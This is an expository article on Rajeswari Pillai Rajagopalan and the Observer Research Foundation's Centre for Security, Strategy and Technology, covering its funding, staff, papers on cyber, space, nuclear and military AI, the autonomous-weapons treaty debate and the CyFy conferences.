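# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan and the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology at the Observer Research Foundation

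## The centre, its director and its research programme

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian specialist in space and nuclear security who until 2024 directed the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST) at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. The centre's researchers write about cyber security, space, nuclear and biological hazards, and the military and civilian uses of artificial intelligence. Rajagopalan herself tends to write about space, nuclear policy and Asia's military rivalries, and from 2018 to 2024 she wrote a weekly column on these subjects for The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs. She now works in Canberra as a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government on defence and security.

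A research centre inside a think tank is a permanent team with its own director and field. It has no official powers and does not teach students. Its researchers write for ministries, diplomats and the press, and at ORF they publish short web commentaries, "issue briefs", special reports and edited volumes. They also respond to government consultations. Trisha Ray, Shravishtha Ajaykumar and Sameer Patil, all from the centre, sent India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology their recommendations on the draft data protection bill of 2022. The centre's researchers also take part in semi-official diplomacy. Ray wrote up a dialogue on cyber issues between India and the Southeast Asian states, held in the "Track 1.5" format, which brings together officials and outside experts. The recommendations and Ray's paper are both in the centre's publication list, ORF's *Issue Briefs*.

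### Who pays for ORF

ORF discloses its donors by quarter. Its *Domestic contributions received* covers April 2016 to March 2025. Reliance Industries, the Indian oil, retail and telecoms conglomerate, gave core funding, which is not tied to a single project, in 35 of those 36 quarters. Most other domestic donors funded particular projects, and India's Ministry of External Affairs was often among them.

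Between April 2022 and March 2023, when Rajagopalan was director throughout, Reliance gave ORF 170 million rupees out of a domestic total of about 234 million. Foreign donors gave more, roughly 340 million based on the entries in ORF's *Foreign contributions received*, so Reliance provided about 30 per cent of all donations. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office was the largest foreign donor that year, ahead of the Gates Foundation and the US State Department.

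Two American arms makers also gave money. Lockheed Martin's Indian subsidiary paid for projects in the last quarters of 2021, 2022 and 2023, and General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which builds the Predator and Reaper drones, contributed in February and December 2023. Each gift was between four and just over seven million rupees. The gifts are relevant because the centre publishes on defence technology, but ORF does not state which centre or paper each gift supported, so the declarations alone do not establish that arms makers funded the centre's work.

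### Her career and the centre's dates

Rajagopalan was a research officer at the Institute of Defence Studies and Analyses, a New Delhi institute close to the defence ministry, before she entered government. According to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) biography of her, she was an assistant director in the National Security Council Secretariat, the staff behind India's top security policy body, from 2003 to 2007, and then joined ORF. She later became head of its Nuclear and Space Policy Initiative. She still held that post, according to Quartz's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, when she became technical adviser to the UN Group of Governmental Experts on preventing an arms race in outer space, a body of specialists appointed by states. She advised the group from July 2018 to July 2019.

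In 2020 she co-chaired a group on strategic technologies for the Indian government's new science and innovation policy, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*. She came to AI late, from a background in arms control. Her earlier books deal with Chinese military strategy (2009), rivalry among Asia's great powers (2012), nuclear security in India (2015) and space policy (2017).

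ORF does not appear to have published a founding date for the centre. In October 2020, a joint report by ORF and ASPI still listed Rajagopalan at the Nuclear and Space Policy Initiative and Ray at a separate Cyber Initiative. In October 2021, ORF introduced Rajagopalan as the centre's director at CyFy, its technology conference. Weaker evidence points to spring 2021. The Carnegie Council's undated biographical note, *Trisha Ray*, places Ray at the centre and appears beside a podcast of 19 April 2021. The oldest of Rajagopalan's commentaries that ORF files under the centre also date from April 2021, and her commentaries from earlier that year are not filed there. ORF most likely merged the two initiatives in early 2021, but the only evidence for this is staff titles and how ORF files commentaries. The date of Rajagopalan's appointment is also unclear, though she held the post by October 2021.

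Her departure is a little easier to date. ORF still called her director in February 2024, and its dated list of her commentaries ends in mid-May that year. The only source that gives a month for her move is *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, a page on The Org, a website that compiles company organisation charts. It lists her ASPI post as starting in August 2024. Such sites copy from elsewhere and make mistakes, but the date is consistent with The Diplomat, which gave her affiliation as ASPI by December. These dates suggest she was director for about three years.

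Sameer Patil is now the centre's director. ORF's page *Sameer Patil* gives no starting date. He works from Mumbai, mainly on cyber security, and like Rajagopalan he is a former member of the National Security Council Secretariat.

### Who wrote on what

ORF's list of the centre's output is a poor guide to those three years on its own. It includes *Global Nuclear Security*, which Rajagopalan edited in 2018, and a commentary on the exploding pagers that struck Hezbollah in September 2024, by which time she had probably left. Most entries have no date, but they run from newest to oldest within each format, so many can be roughly dated from nearby entries whose dates can be established.

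Rajagopalan covered space herself, writing commentaries under the centre's name on Russia's anti-satellite missile test in November 2021, on a proposed ban on such tests a year later, and on the cyber security of satellites in April 2024. Chaitanya Giri's pieces on space begin to appear around the middle of 2024, roughly when hers stop. She regularly wrote about nuclear security with Pulkit Mohan. Their paper *India's Nuclear Security Regime*, from about the middle of 2022, covers physical protection and crisis management. Mohan wrote separately about cyber threats to nuclear plants.

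Patil and Ray did most of the work on cyber security, with Prateek Tripathi contributing on online gaming, until Rajagopalan wrote her own issue brief in 2024. In critical technologies, governments' term for things like chips, telecoms networks and batteries, Rajagopalan covered semiconductors and supply chains, and Tripathi covered quantum computing. Ajaykumar covered biosecurity. She is an associate fellow whose remit covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, according to ORF's *Shravishtha Ajaykumar*. Her briefs on laboratory safety and genetic engineering came out after February 2024, at the very end of Rajagopalan's tenure or later.

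Rajagopalan is not named on any of the listed papers on civilian AI governance. Ray was the first to lead work on that subject. According to ORF's *Trisha Ray*, she led projects at the centre on AI governance, data protection and the regulation of online platforms before moving to the Atlantic Council in Washington. Her report *Common but Different Futures*, on unequal access to AI and climate change, appeared between late 2020 and mid-2022, so it may slightly predate the centre. The clearest example from Rajagopalan's directorship is *AI Governance in India: Aspirations and Apprehensions*, by Pranjal Sharma, Anirban Sarma, Amoha Basrur and Tripathi, which ORF published between late 2022 and December 2023.

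Later papers are harder to link to Rajagopalan's tenure. In the report *Moving Horizons*, Samir Saran, Anulekha Nandi and Patil proposed a "risk-based" framework for regulating AI, in which obligations grow with the harm a system could do. The report came out after December 2023, but it is unclear whether this was before or after Rajagopalan left. Nandi's commentary *AI alignment as responsible innovation* was published between July and September 2024, too late to credit to Rajagopalan with any confidence.

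The work on AI that Rajagopalan published under her own name was either military, in two edited collections on future warfare, or about hardware, as in her April 2024 commentary on American restrictions on AI chips for China. She may have had more to do with the AI governance work than the bylines suggest, since a director can commission a paper or send it back for rewriting without signing it.

### From an Australian partnership to the Quad

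Rajagopalan's policy papers share the argument that states wary of China should cooperate on technology, which she was making before the centre existed. *Critical technologies and the Indo-Pacific* (Bachhawat, Cave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a technology partnership between India and Australia. Rajagopalan and Ray worked on it at ORF, and the other three authors were at ASPI. The Australian High Commission in New Delhi gave a grant of A$40,000 for the report, which the two institutes split equally. ORF's half seems to have come through ASPI, which paid it a little over half a million rupees in July 2020 and about the same in August.

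The argument is that most countries buy their technology from others and long chose mainly on price, but now also have to consider who the supplier answers to. India and Australia had both concluded that China would not rise peacefully and had begun to shut Chinese firms out of their 5G mobile networks, which left buyers with little choice beyond Nokia and Ericsson. In June 2020 their prime ministers had signed nine agreements, including one on cyber and critical technologies that came with A$12.7 million for research. The Diplomat's *New Think Tank Report Presents Ambitious Agenda for Australia India Tech Cooperation* (2020) reported 14 recommendations to the two governments for building on this cooperation.

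Most of the proposals use one country's strengths to fill the other's gaps. India had promised US$1.12 billion over five years for quantum technology but was short of laboratories and experimental experience, which Australia had, so the report suggests doctoral scholarships and researcher exchanges as a cheap first step. China produced about 80 per cent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets, batteries and electronics. Australia came second with 11 per cent, while India had a fifth of world reserves but had barely mined them. For space, Bachhawat and colleagues recommend that the two countries jointly monitor the oceans by satellite and mediate between rival proposals on space security. They point out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in space but does not mention conventional ones, an omission that Rajagopalan has often discussed.

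The report's section on AI covers only civilian uses and does not mention weapons. It describes two countries with lively AI industries but no formal policy to support them, and recommends work on health care, farming, education and "smart cities". It puts strong data protection law first, on the grounds that neither country will let its data cross the border unless it trusts the other's rules. It also recommends investment in training, since many graduates of both countries leave for the United States.

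The report is unusually frank for a work of advocacy. It names "rising illiberalism in India", including internet shutdowns and the treatment of minorities, as an obstacle on the Australian side. It also names Australia's 2008 withdrawal from the Quad, its grouping with India, Japan and the United States, as a reason for Indian distrust. The report's weakness is that nearly all the cooperation it describes is potential. The authors say there was little technology cooperation to build on, and they cite no earlier joint project whose results might show that the matching works.

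Three years later Rajagopalan made the same case for four countries. She wrote *Critical technologies supply chains* for a dialogue that the Australian National University held in September 2023, and ORF posted it that December, which puts it safely within her directorship. It is only three pages long. Two developments, she argues, turned dependence on China into a danger: the concentration of manufacturing there, and a political climate in which Beijing has become willing to use that position as a weapon. The Quad countries had noticed, but they responded alone or in pairs. Australia worked with the United States on mapping minerals and India worked with Japan on processing rare earths, while bans on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei were each country's own affair. (Huawei had itself given ORF a million rupees in late 2016.)

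She recommends that the four Quad countries act jointly, train more people for the chip industry and push hard to set standards for telecoms networks. Her most interesting recommendation is that the Quad have plans ready to help firms hit by retaliation, as the American chip company Micron was after Washington and its partners restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China. She does not say who would pay or how much. She also asserts that larger groups of countries act more effectively. One might object that they are slower to agree and that their industries compete. Her own remark that cooperation "will not pan out organically", least of all for India with its history and structural constraints, tends to support the objection. The paper does not explain what those constraints are.

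Rajagopalan's issue brief of February 2024, *Fixing Cyber Vulnerabilities*, starts from the claim that the pandemic moved medicine, payments and office work online faster than countries could protect them. Its main examples are from India. In November 2022 an apparent ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, disrupted the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi and allegedly exposed some 40 million patient profiles. In October 2023 an American security firm reported that the personal details of more than 800 million Indians were for sale. She describes similar problems in the other Quad countries. Ransomware stopped Japan's largest port, Nagoya, for two days in July 2023, and Australia recorded about 94,000 cybercrimes in a year, 23 per cent more than the year before.

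She worries most about attackers getting into a network at all, whether or not they take anything. Much of her advice to organisations is therefore about preparation, such as appointing security officers, rehearsing attacks and taking out cyber insurance. She also recommends the "zero-trust" model, in which a network checks every user at every step, including staff who are already inside. This reflects her background in nuclear security, where specialists have long worried about insiders who know a plant's weak points.

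She proposes that the Quad's four national computer emergency teams share threat intelligence, that the four governments keep a common index of threats and vulnerabilities, which need not be public, and that India's Defence Cyber Agency open regular talks with its three counterparts. She considers agreement among all states on rules for cyberspace unachievable for now, so she favours several smaller coalitions that each agree on what they can and take the results to a larger forum. India would speak for developing countries within the Quad.

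The index and the military link are the newest of these ideas, since the Quad's leaders had already agreed in 2022 to share threat information, as Rajagopalan acknowledges in a footnote. She should treat her evidence more cautiously. Much of it comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they count, and the totals are not always consistent. She gives 112,474 cyber security incidents for India in 2023 and, in the same sentence, more than 429,000 against financial institutions alone in the first half of that year. The two figures must use different definitions, which she does not explain. Her case for cooperation still holds, since nobody doubts that attacks are frequent, but we cannot tell from these figures how fast the problem is growing or where a government should spend first.

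The centre continued to work on the theme after she left. In March 2025, *Strengthening the Quad's Regulatory Diplomacy on Cybersecurity* (Patil, Sarma and Chandola 2025) discussed the four countries' domestic regulations and the benefits of aligning them, a subject her brief had mostly left out.

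## The centre's publications on military AI

Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, from predicting when an aircraft part will fail to choosing what to attack. Most of the controversy concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention once activated. The centre's main publications on military AI are Rajagopalan's two edited collections, which ORF published jointly with the Global Policy Journal.

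The first, Rajagopalan's *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022), contains 18 essays on what future wars might look like, where states will fight them and what new technology will contribute. Four of the contributors are retired Indian officers. Others worked at the Red Cross, the UN's disarmament research institute, ASPI, or universities in Japan and South Africa. Only one essay, by Ravindra Singh Panwar, is mainly about AI. The closing essay, which Rajagopalan wrote with two colleagues, has four paragraphs on the subject. There are about three essays each on cyber operations and space.

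### Panwar on autonomous weapons

Panwar is a retired lieutenant general who spent his career in the Indian Army's signals corps. His essay gives his own views, not Rajagopalan's, although she and her co-authors relied on an earlier article of his.

Panwar begins by separating autonomy from AI. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1978, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without a human decision and without AI. Panwar also lists the Israeli Harop, which destroys enemy radars by crashing into them, as a fully autonomous weapon without AI. Machine learning makes such weapons more capable but creates new problems. Unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned data can mislead a system, and even its developers may be unable to explain its decisions. The system can also fail catastrophically in unusual situations. If it keeps learning after deployment, it may come to behave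 differently from the version the army tested.

How much control people should keep is harder to settle. Specialists often classify weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" and approves each attack, "on the loop" and supervises with the ability to intervene, or "out of the loop". Panwar finds these categories too neat, because a weapon can navigate by itself and still need permission to fire. Human Rights Watch and its allies want "meaningful human control" over each attack. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", exercised throughout a weapon's development and use. A commander who fixed the area, the hours and the type of target in advance might satisfy the American standard but not the campaigners'. Panwar thinks disagreement over the level of control is perhaps the main obstacle to a treaty.

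His own proposal is to regulate by risk, using a model that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva was developing. It has five classes:

- autonomous nuclear weapons, which no state should develop
- swarms and fully autonomous weapons
- defensive and semi-autonomous weapons
- software that supports critical decisions, such as where to deploy forces
- logistics and maintenance software

Lower-risk systems would face less strict testing and oversight. This is more practical than applying one rule to everything, but the classes overlap. Phalanx is both fully autonomous and defensive, so it fits the second and third classes. Software that recommends targets to an officer would apparently belong in the fourth class and so face less scrutiny than a defensive gun, although an officer who trusts it too readily could kill many more people.

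Panwar criticises his own country's armed forces for showing little urgency about military AI, even though India set up a task force on it in 2018 and later a council chaired by the defence minister. The 15-year technology roadmap that the forces published in 2018 listed no projects in AI or robotics.

### The closing essay

Rajagopalan wrote the closing essay with Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan, both researchers at the centre. The three cover cyber, AI, nuclear weapons and space in turn, and argue that competition between states is why there are no agreed global rules for any of the new technologies.

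Leekha, Mohan and Rajagopalan set out three objections to LAWS under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians, and critics doubt that a machine can. Proportionality forbids attacks that cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the military gain. The third objection concerns legal review, the duty of states to check that their weapons comply with international law. They write that LAWS may "violate" this principle, though the duty falls on governments rather than weapons. Panwar's point about learning after deployment explains the objection better, since a review cannot establish that a weapon will remain compliant if its behaviour later changes.

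They also report the replies of supporters, who say that autonomous weapons could reduce the number of soldiers on the battlefield and that an army can sacrifice a machine. Supporters add that a machine's lack of emotions may reduce harm to civilians, and that it may be too early to judge the legality of LAWS because states could use them where there are few civilians, such as at sea.

These replies vary in strength. Saving soldiers is a benefit, but it does not answer an objection about civilians. A machine will not shoot out of fear or revenge, but the critics' complaint is that machines lack the judgement to weigh lives against military advantage, as proportionality requires. The naval example is the best reply, because telling military targets from civilians is much easier in open water. It is also a concession, because it defends LAWS only in certain places, which is a reason for rules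 on where states may use them.

States have discussed such rules since 2017 in the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, which critics found vague. Supporters of legally binding rules criticised the compromise proposals for doing too little, and opponents criticised them for doing too much.

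The paper attributes this to geopolitics, but its best evidence concerns cyberspace and outer space, where it says Western states want to apply the right of self-defence while China and Russia resist. It shows no such division between blocs over LAWS. The proposals for binding rules that it cites came from Latin American states, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the Philippines, none of which is a great power.

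They expect no early treaty, so they recommend political agreements as a first step, including confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce mistrust) and hotlines between military operations offices. They also want technical norms to make offensive operations safer, and expect these to produce more specific results than political norms alone. Because much of the technology has both civilian and military uses, they propose that companies share information with governments, join in research and take part in drills. They do not say which companies should do this or what would persuade those companies to reveal commercial secrets.

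### From a disabled satellite to nuclear alert

Leekha, Mohan and Rajagopalan are more concrete about nuclear danger. The following example combines elements they describe in separate passages. Suppose that A and B are hostile nuclear powers and A depends on a satellite to detect missile launches.

1. A cyberattack disables the satellite. The authors expect states to find this method attractive because it costs less than an anti-satellite missile and is hard to trace.
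2. A does not know who did it or why. B may have blinded A before a nuclear strike, but the culprit could also be a third country or a criminal group. At first A may not even be able to rule out a technical fault.
3. A has to act on a guess. If B is about to strike and A waits, A may lose its leaders or the missiles it needs to retaliate. If B is not and A fires, A has started a nuclear war by mistake.
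4. States that foresee this danger come to prefer launch-on-warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed.

The last step of the argument is weaker than it appears, because in the closing essay launch-on-warning follows from a general fear of surprise attack, not from the loss of a satellite. A state without its satellites would have to depend on ground radar, which usually detects missiles later, giving the state less warning and less time to check for a false alarm. A cyberattack of this kind is therefore most dangerous when the victim already keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning.

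Anonymity could also discourage retaliation, because a government that does not know who attacked it has no obvious target. The authors think any use of an anti-satellite weapon would call for an immediate response, but that requires knowing who the attacker is, and a missile is easier to trace than a computer intrusion. The example does not depend on AI, though the authors warn in general terms that AI and cyber capabilities add to the risks around nuclear command systems.

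A hotline would help in some versions of this crisis. If the satellite failed by itself or a third party attacked it, B has good reason to say so quickly and offer evidence. But if B did attack, it would probably issue the same denial. A could judge the denial better if the two sides had already exchanged information about their satellites and exercises, which is an argument for setting up confidence-building measures before a crisis. These measures can prevent a war that neither side wants, but offer little protection against an enemy that has decided to strike.

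### Drones and Indian preparedness

ORF returned to military AI in April 2023 with *Emerging Technologies and India's Defence Preparedness*, a special report by researchers at ORF and the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore (Bommakanti, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). Rajagopalan did not co-write it. The report covers what the Indian forces should do with the new weapons and gives much less space to the law.

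Yogesh Joshi, who wrote the section on autonomous weapons, warns against expecting drones to win wars by themselves. Azerbaijan's drones succeeded against Armenia, he argues, largely because Armenia had decrepit air defences and its troops neglected camouflage. Ukraine's drones did well against Russia's first assault on Kyiv because the Russians had prepared badly. India faces two well-armed neighbours across disputed borders, and most of its armed drones are propeller-driven and vulnerable to air defences. Joshi therefore recommends using drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, to attack Chinese air defences and supply bases. He also recommends better surveillance drones for the border. He found that none of India's three armed services had a doctrine for using drones.

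The argument is sensible, but Joshi uses the term LAWS loosely. He admits that only a weapon that makes its own decisions is fully autonomous, yet he draws most of his evidence from armed drones in general, many of which have human pilots on the ground. This evidence shows how such drones performed against weak and strong defences, but it is less useful for judging what would happen if the pilots were no longer needed.

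Antara Vats gives a more favourable account of Indian progress than Panwar. She writes that after an exhibition in July 2022 the defence ministry documented 75 uses of AI at an advanced stage of deployment, and that the forces were working on about 100 more. They include software that looks for patterns in drone footage, rail-mounted robots that recognise faces at the border, and a system that predicts equipment failures in aircraft. A wearable device to translate Mandarin was under development. This suggests that Panwar relied too much on the 2018 roadmap. But the number of projects does not show how well they work, and the army's deputy chief called the results so far "very rudimentary". Vats herself asks for research to reduce false alarms and missed threats on the battlefield.

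### Swarms, language models and accidents

The second collection, *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies* (Rajagopalan and Patil, 2024), devotes a larger share to AI than the first did, with four of its 13 essays on AI or drone swarms. Rajagopalan's own chapter is about China's nuclear forces. ORF dates the collection to 12 February 2024, near the end of her directorship.

Zachary Kallenborn explains that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their actions, are likely to become autonomous because one person cannot direct thousands of drones at once. Communication between the drones makes a swarm useful but also lets errors spread. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks, others may follow. He regards large armed swarms as potential weapons of mass destruction.

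Amoha Basrur's essay is about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. She describes a trial in which journalists gave a military language model 60,000 pages of data, including American and Chinese military documents. The model answered questions about a war over Taiwan within seconds, but she does not report how good the answers were. She warns that such models can invent facts, and that fast decisions without human oversight could escalate a conflict unintentionally. At the time, she expected the main benefits to come in administration, logistics and training.

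Michael Depp argues that autonomy will develop faster in the air and at sea than on land, where the terrain varies and soldiers hide among civilians. In one test he cites, people had to approach a detection system without being recognised. All of them succeeded, some by hiding in boxes or dressing as trees. He concludes that armies will gain most from AI in the aircraft and ships that support them.

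Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote the essay that adds most to the legal debate. The closing essay of 2022 was about whether autonomous weapons could obey the law. Bruun asks how to tell, after a weapon has killed civilians, whether the deaths were an accident or a violation. They are probably an accident if nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented them, but a state that knew of the risk and did not take feasible precautions may have broken the law. AI makes this harder to judge because the person who activates a weapon may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

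States have not agreed on legal responsibility for malfunctions. Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts even when a malfunction causes them, whereas the United States argued in 2021 that harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. Prosecutors who charge an individual with a war crime must also prove intent, and lawyers disagree on whether recklessness is enough. It is easier to hold a state responsible, for example for training its soldiers badly.

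Bruun proposes that developers record the failures they find in testing, so that investigators can later establish whether a risk was known. She recommends that inquiries look for faulty training and procedures as well as a guilty individual. These proposals are more precise than the hotlines and dialogues of 2022, and a government could adopt them without waiting for its rivals. But they depend on armed forces keeping honest records that might later be used against them.

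### Rivalry and the deadlock over LAWS

A review conference held by the CCW's members in Geneva in November 2026 tested the claim that rivalry blocks agreement. Before the meeting, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described it as a chance to consider what could become the basis of an instrument on LAWS. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported on the first day that Russia was holding up proceedings in a dispute over the rights of observers.

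Support for a treaty was nonetheless broad. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour halfway through (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC called for action to preserve human control over the use of force. But the convention works by consensus, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Instead they told the GGE on LAWS to keep drafting until 2028 and left it to recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

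Hostility between blocs does not explain this outcome, because the United States and its partners are not on one side with Russia and China on the other. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by Rajagopalan's former employer, the Institute of Defence Studies and Analyses, sorts states into three camps. About 30 want a complete ban, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and China, although China is pursuing military AI itself. A second group, which includes India, Japan, the United States and most of the large European countries, accepts autonomous weapons under some form of human control. Russia leads a third group, which considers existing law sufficient. The United States and India lean towards this view, so the United States is closer to Russia than to many smaller democracies on the question of a new treaty.

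Rivalry has a more indirect effect. A state that fears its neighbour does not want to give up a weapon the neighbour may keep, whatever either says in Geneva. This gives the leading military powers a shared interest in avoiding binding limits, and the consensus rule lets a few of them block the rest. Panwar's explanation also remains plausible, since states still have no common definition of autonomy. Leekha, Mohan and Rajagopalan end by blaming the lack of consensus among major powers, and that conclusion has held up better than their broader claim about geopolitical competition.

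### India's position and the case for voluntary rules

India opposes a binding treaty for now. According to IDSA, India holds that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people must be accountable for what the weapons do, and that legal restrictions should be based on a weapon's effects, not its technology. The CCW, for instance, bans lasers designed to blind people, but not lasers in general. India also argues that autonomous weapons may aim more precisely and so spare civilians, and that a treaty written too early could hold back civilian technology.

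The strategic reason is China and Pakistan. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let some states keep weapons that it denied to others, and India fears another unequal bargain. It did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which ban those weapons for everyone. That record suggests that India might accept a universal, verifiable ban. However, verification would be difficult because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

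India wants a voluntary political declaration based on the 11 principles of 2019 and wants the talks to stay in the CCW, so the outcome in Geneva suits it for now. Leekha, Mohan and Rajagopalan recommended something similar in 2022, but they proposed voluntary steps because states could not agree on more, while India considers binding rules premature in any case.

The best argument against relying on such a declaration is in their own essay, which quotes a commentator's remark that norms "always struggle" when they meet core national interests. Military technology is plainly a core interest for India, and ISAS (2026) describes AI and other new technologies as increasingly central to the country's security strategy. The United States has sponsored a declaration on military AI since 2023, and 58 countries had signed it by IDSA's count. It calls for rigorous testing, audits and approval by senior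 officials for the most consequential systems. It is not legally binding, and neither IDSA nor the 2022 essay gives an example of a state that abandoned a weapon because of such a promise.

States are more likely to adopt voluntary measures that serve their own interests. No army wants a weapon that attacks its own troops or starts a war by accident, so common testing standards and records of failures could spread without a treaty. IDSA recommends that India promote such standards, and India's defence research organisation has already published guidelines for evaluating whether military AI is reliable and safe. Such guidelines could prevent some of the accidents Bruun describes, but they would not stop a government from building an autonomous weapon that works as intended.

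## Conferences: CyFy and the Raisina Dialogue

CyFy is ORF's conference on technology, security and society. Each October, ministers, officials, company executives, academics and campaigners spend about three days discussing subjects from data protection to cyberwar. ORF publishes a volume of essays to go with the event.

CyFy is older than the centre. Its October 2019 agenda (Observer Research Foundation, 2019) lists five co-chairs, two of them from ORF: its president, Samir Saran, and Arun Sukumar, who headed its Technology and Media Initiative. The others worked for Twitter, the software company Salesforce and a firm called EXEDEC. The programme already covered military AI, with a dinner panel on autonomous weapons whose speakers included a Japanese lieutenant colonel and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Trisha Ray, then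 a junior fellow at ORF, spoke at another dinner about bias in algorithms.

In 2021, the centre's staff ran CyFy. According to the Observer Research Foundation's *ORF CyFy 2021 Inaugural Session* (2021), Rajagopalan gave welcome remarks alongside ORF's chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, and Ray, who chaired CyFy. Ray chaired it again in 2022, with Sameer Patil as co-chair. Rajagopalan therefore headed the team, but her colleagues were responsible for running the conference.

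### CyFy 2022

The 2022 programme, Observer Research Foundation's *Conform or #Cancel* (2022), covers 26 to 28 October and lists just under 30 moderated panels, along with keynotes, short talks and invitation-only workshops. Subjects ranged from gig work and electric vehicles to quantum computing and the metaverse. In its statement of the theme of the same name, ORF said the war in Ukraine proved that technology is never neutral, because every platform reflects the politics of whoever controls it. ORF also asked whether technology would make war "more efficient or more cruel", and how to revive the deadlocked talks on governing outer space.

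Rajagopalan moderated three panels, apparently more than anyone else. The first was a half-hour session on the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on space security, a negotiating body open to all member states that had first met that May. Her speakers were Laetitia Zarkan of the UN's disarmament research institute and Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that promotes the safe and sustainable use of space. They had to consider whether states could agree on anything during the war in Ukraine and the spread of counterspace capabilities, the means of disabling another country's satellites.

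Her second panel, over dinner the next evening, was about semiconductors. The organisers wanted to know whether India, which had just begun to subsidise chip-making, should specialise in one part of the supply chain and accept the risks of becoming a bottleneck, or spread its money across several uncertain technologies. The speakers included an IBM engineer, an economist from the Indian mining group Vedanta and a Korean academic. On the last evening she moderated a discussion of partnerships between governments and space companies, with speakers from Blue Origin, the Japanese firm Astroscale and the Indian firm Bellatrix.

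Other people moderated the main panels on AI. Thomas Philbeck, who runs a Swiss consultancy, moderated the panel on AI ethics. It started from the premise that organisations had published more than 160 sets of ethical principles for AI without agreeing on what the principles should be or how to apply them. The speakers, who included a Swiss government official and an analyst from an American research centre, were to discuss whether these principles were "theatre" that helped companies avoid regulation. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor of internet policy, moderated "Cyberwar on Auto-pilot", about attackers who use machine learning to make deepfakes or break into critical systems. Its speakers were to discuss whether these tools would upset the balance of power or strengthen the states that were already most powerful.

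This division of subjects matches the centre's publications. The programme lists the questions for each panel but not the answers, so we can learn her subjects from it but not her arguments.

Her junior colleagues had a good share of the speaking roles. Shravishtha Ajaykumar moderated panels on biotechnology and the metaverse, Antara Vats spoke about civilian drones, and Patil led a dinner discussion on Chinese influence over technology. But Saran held the most prominent conversations, with the Emirati minister for AI, an Indian technology minister and executives from YouTube and Meta.

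Companies also had a large role, sometimes in sessions where their own conduct was at issue. A Microsoft director moderated the panel on whether technology companies have duties under the law of armed conflict. The head of communications at Reliance Industries, ORF's largest domestic donor, moderated a session on surveillance by governments and businesses. An audience would have had reason to wonder which questions a moderator with a stake in the subject would not press, though such a moderator can still run a fair discussion. The other speakers on surveillance included a criminologist and two lawyers or former officials.

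### The CyFy journal

Rajagopalan had a more visible influence on *Digital Debates*, the conference's annual volume, which ORF publishes with the Global Policy Journal. *Digital Debates* (Ray, Warjri and colleagues, 2020) contained nine essays about the pandemic's effects on work, trust and the rivalry between states over technology. A year later Rajagopalan became co-editor and the volume grew to 13 essays, three of them about space. Samson wrote about the links between satellites and nuclear weapons, Daniel Porras, who also worked at the Secure World Foundation, about the failure of UN space talks, and Nivedita Raju about rules for exploring the Moon. Rajagopalan probably brought in the subject of space, and perhaps some of the contributors.

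In their introduction to *Digital Debates*, Ray and Rajagopalan (2021) object to the then-common phrase "new normal". They think it hides how many old inequalities people were building into new technology. They also ask whether worldwide rules and values for the digital world are achievable, or even desirable.

Smriti Parsheera's essay takes up that question for AI, beginning with the principles that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019. They call for AI that serves human well-being, respects rights, can be explained, works safely and has someone accountable for it. The principles are voluntary, and the G20 endorsed them the same year. But the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 states founded in 2020, made support for them a condition of membership, even for countries that had no part in writing them. Members that did not adhere to them could be expelled.

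Parsheera mainly objects that the poorest countries are absent from the Partnership. They can accept the principles as they stand or stay outside and miss what the members learn from each other. She also doubts that the members are as "like-minded" as they suppose. Some democracies that criticise China for using facial recognition to watch its citizens also use it for surveillance. India belongs to the Partnership but refused to join most of the other members in talks on letting data flow freely across borders.

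She still prefers these coalitions to a treaty for now. She argues that states cannot agree on a treaty, citing the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, and that binding rules would be too rigid for a technology whose effects nobody can yet predict. The first reason is stronger, since states can write regular reviews into a treaty or add protocols later. Her remedy is for the G20 to treat the OECD's text as a starting point for debate. China and Russia are members, so this would help with the division into blocs, but it would do little for the poorest countries, which do not belong to the G20 either.

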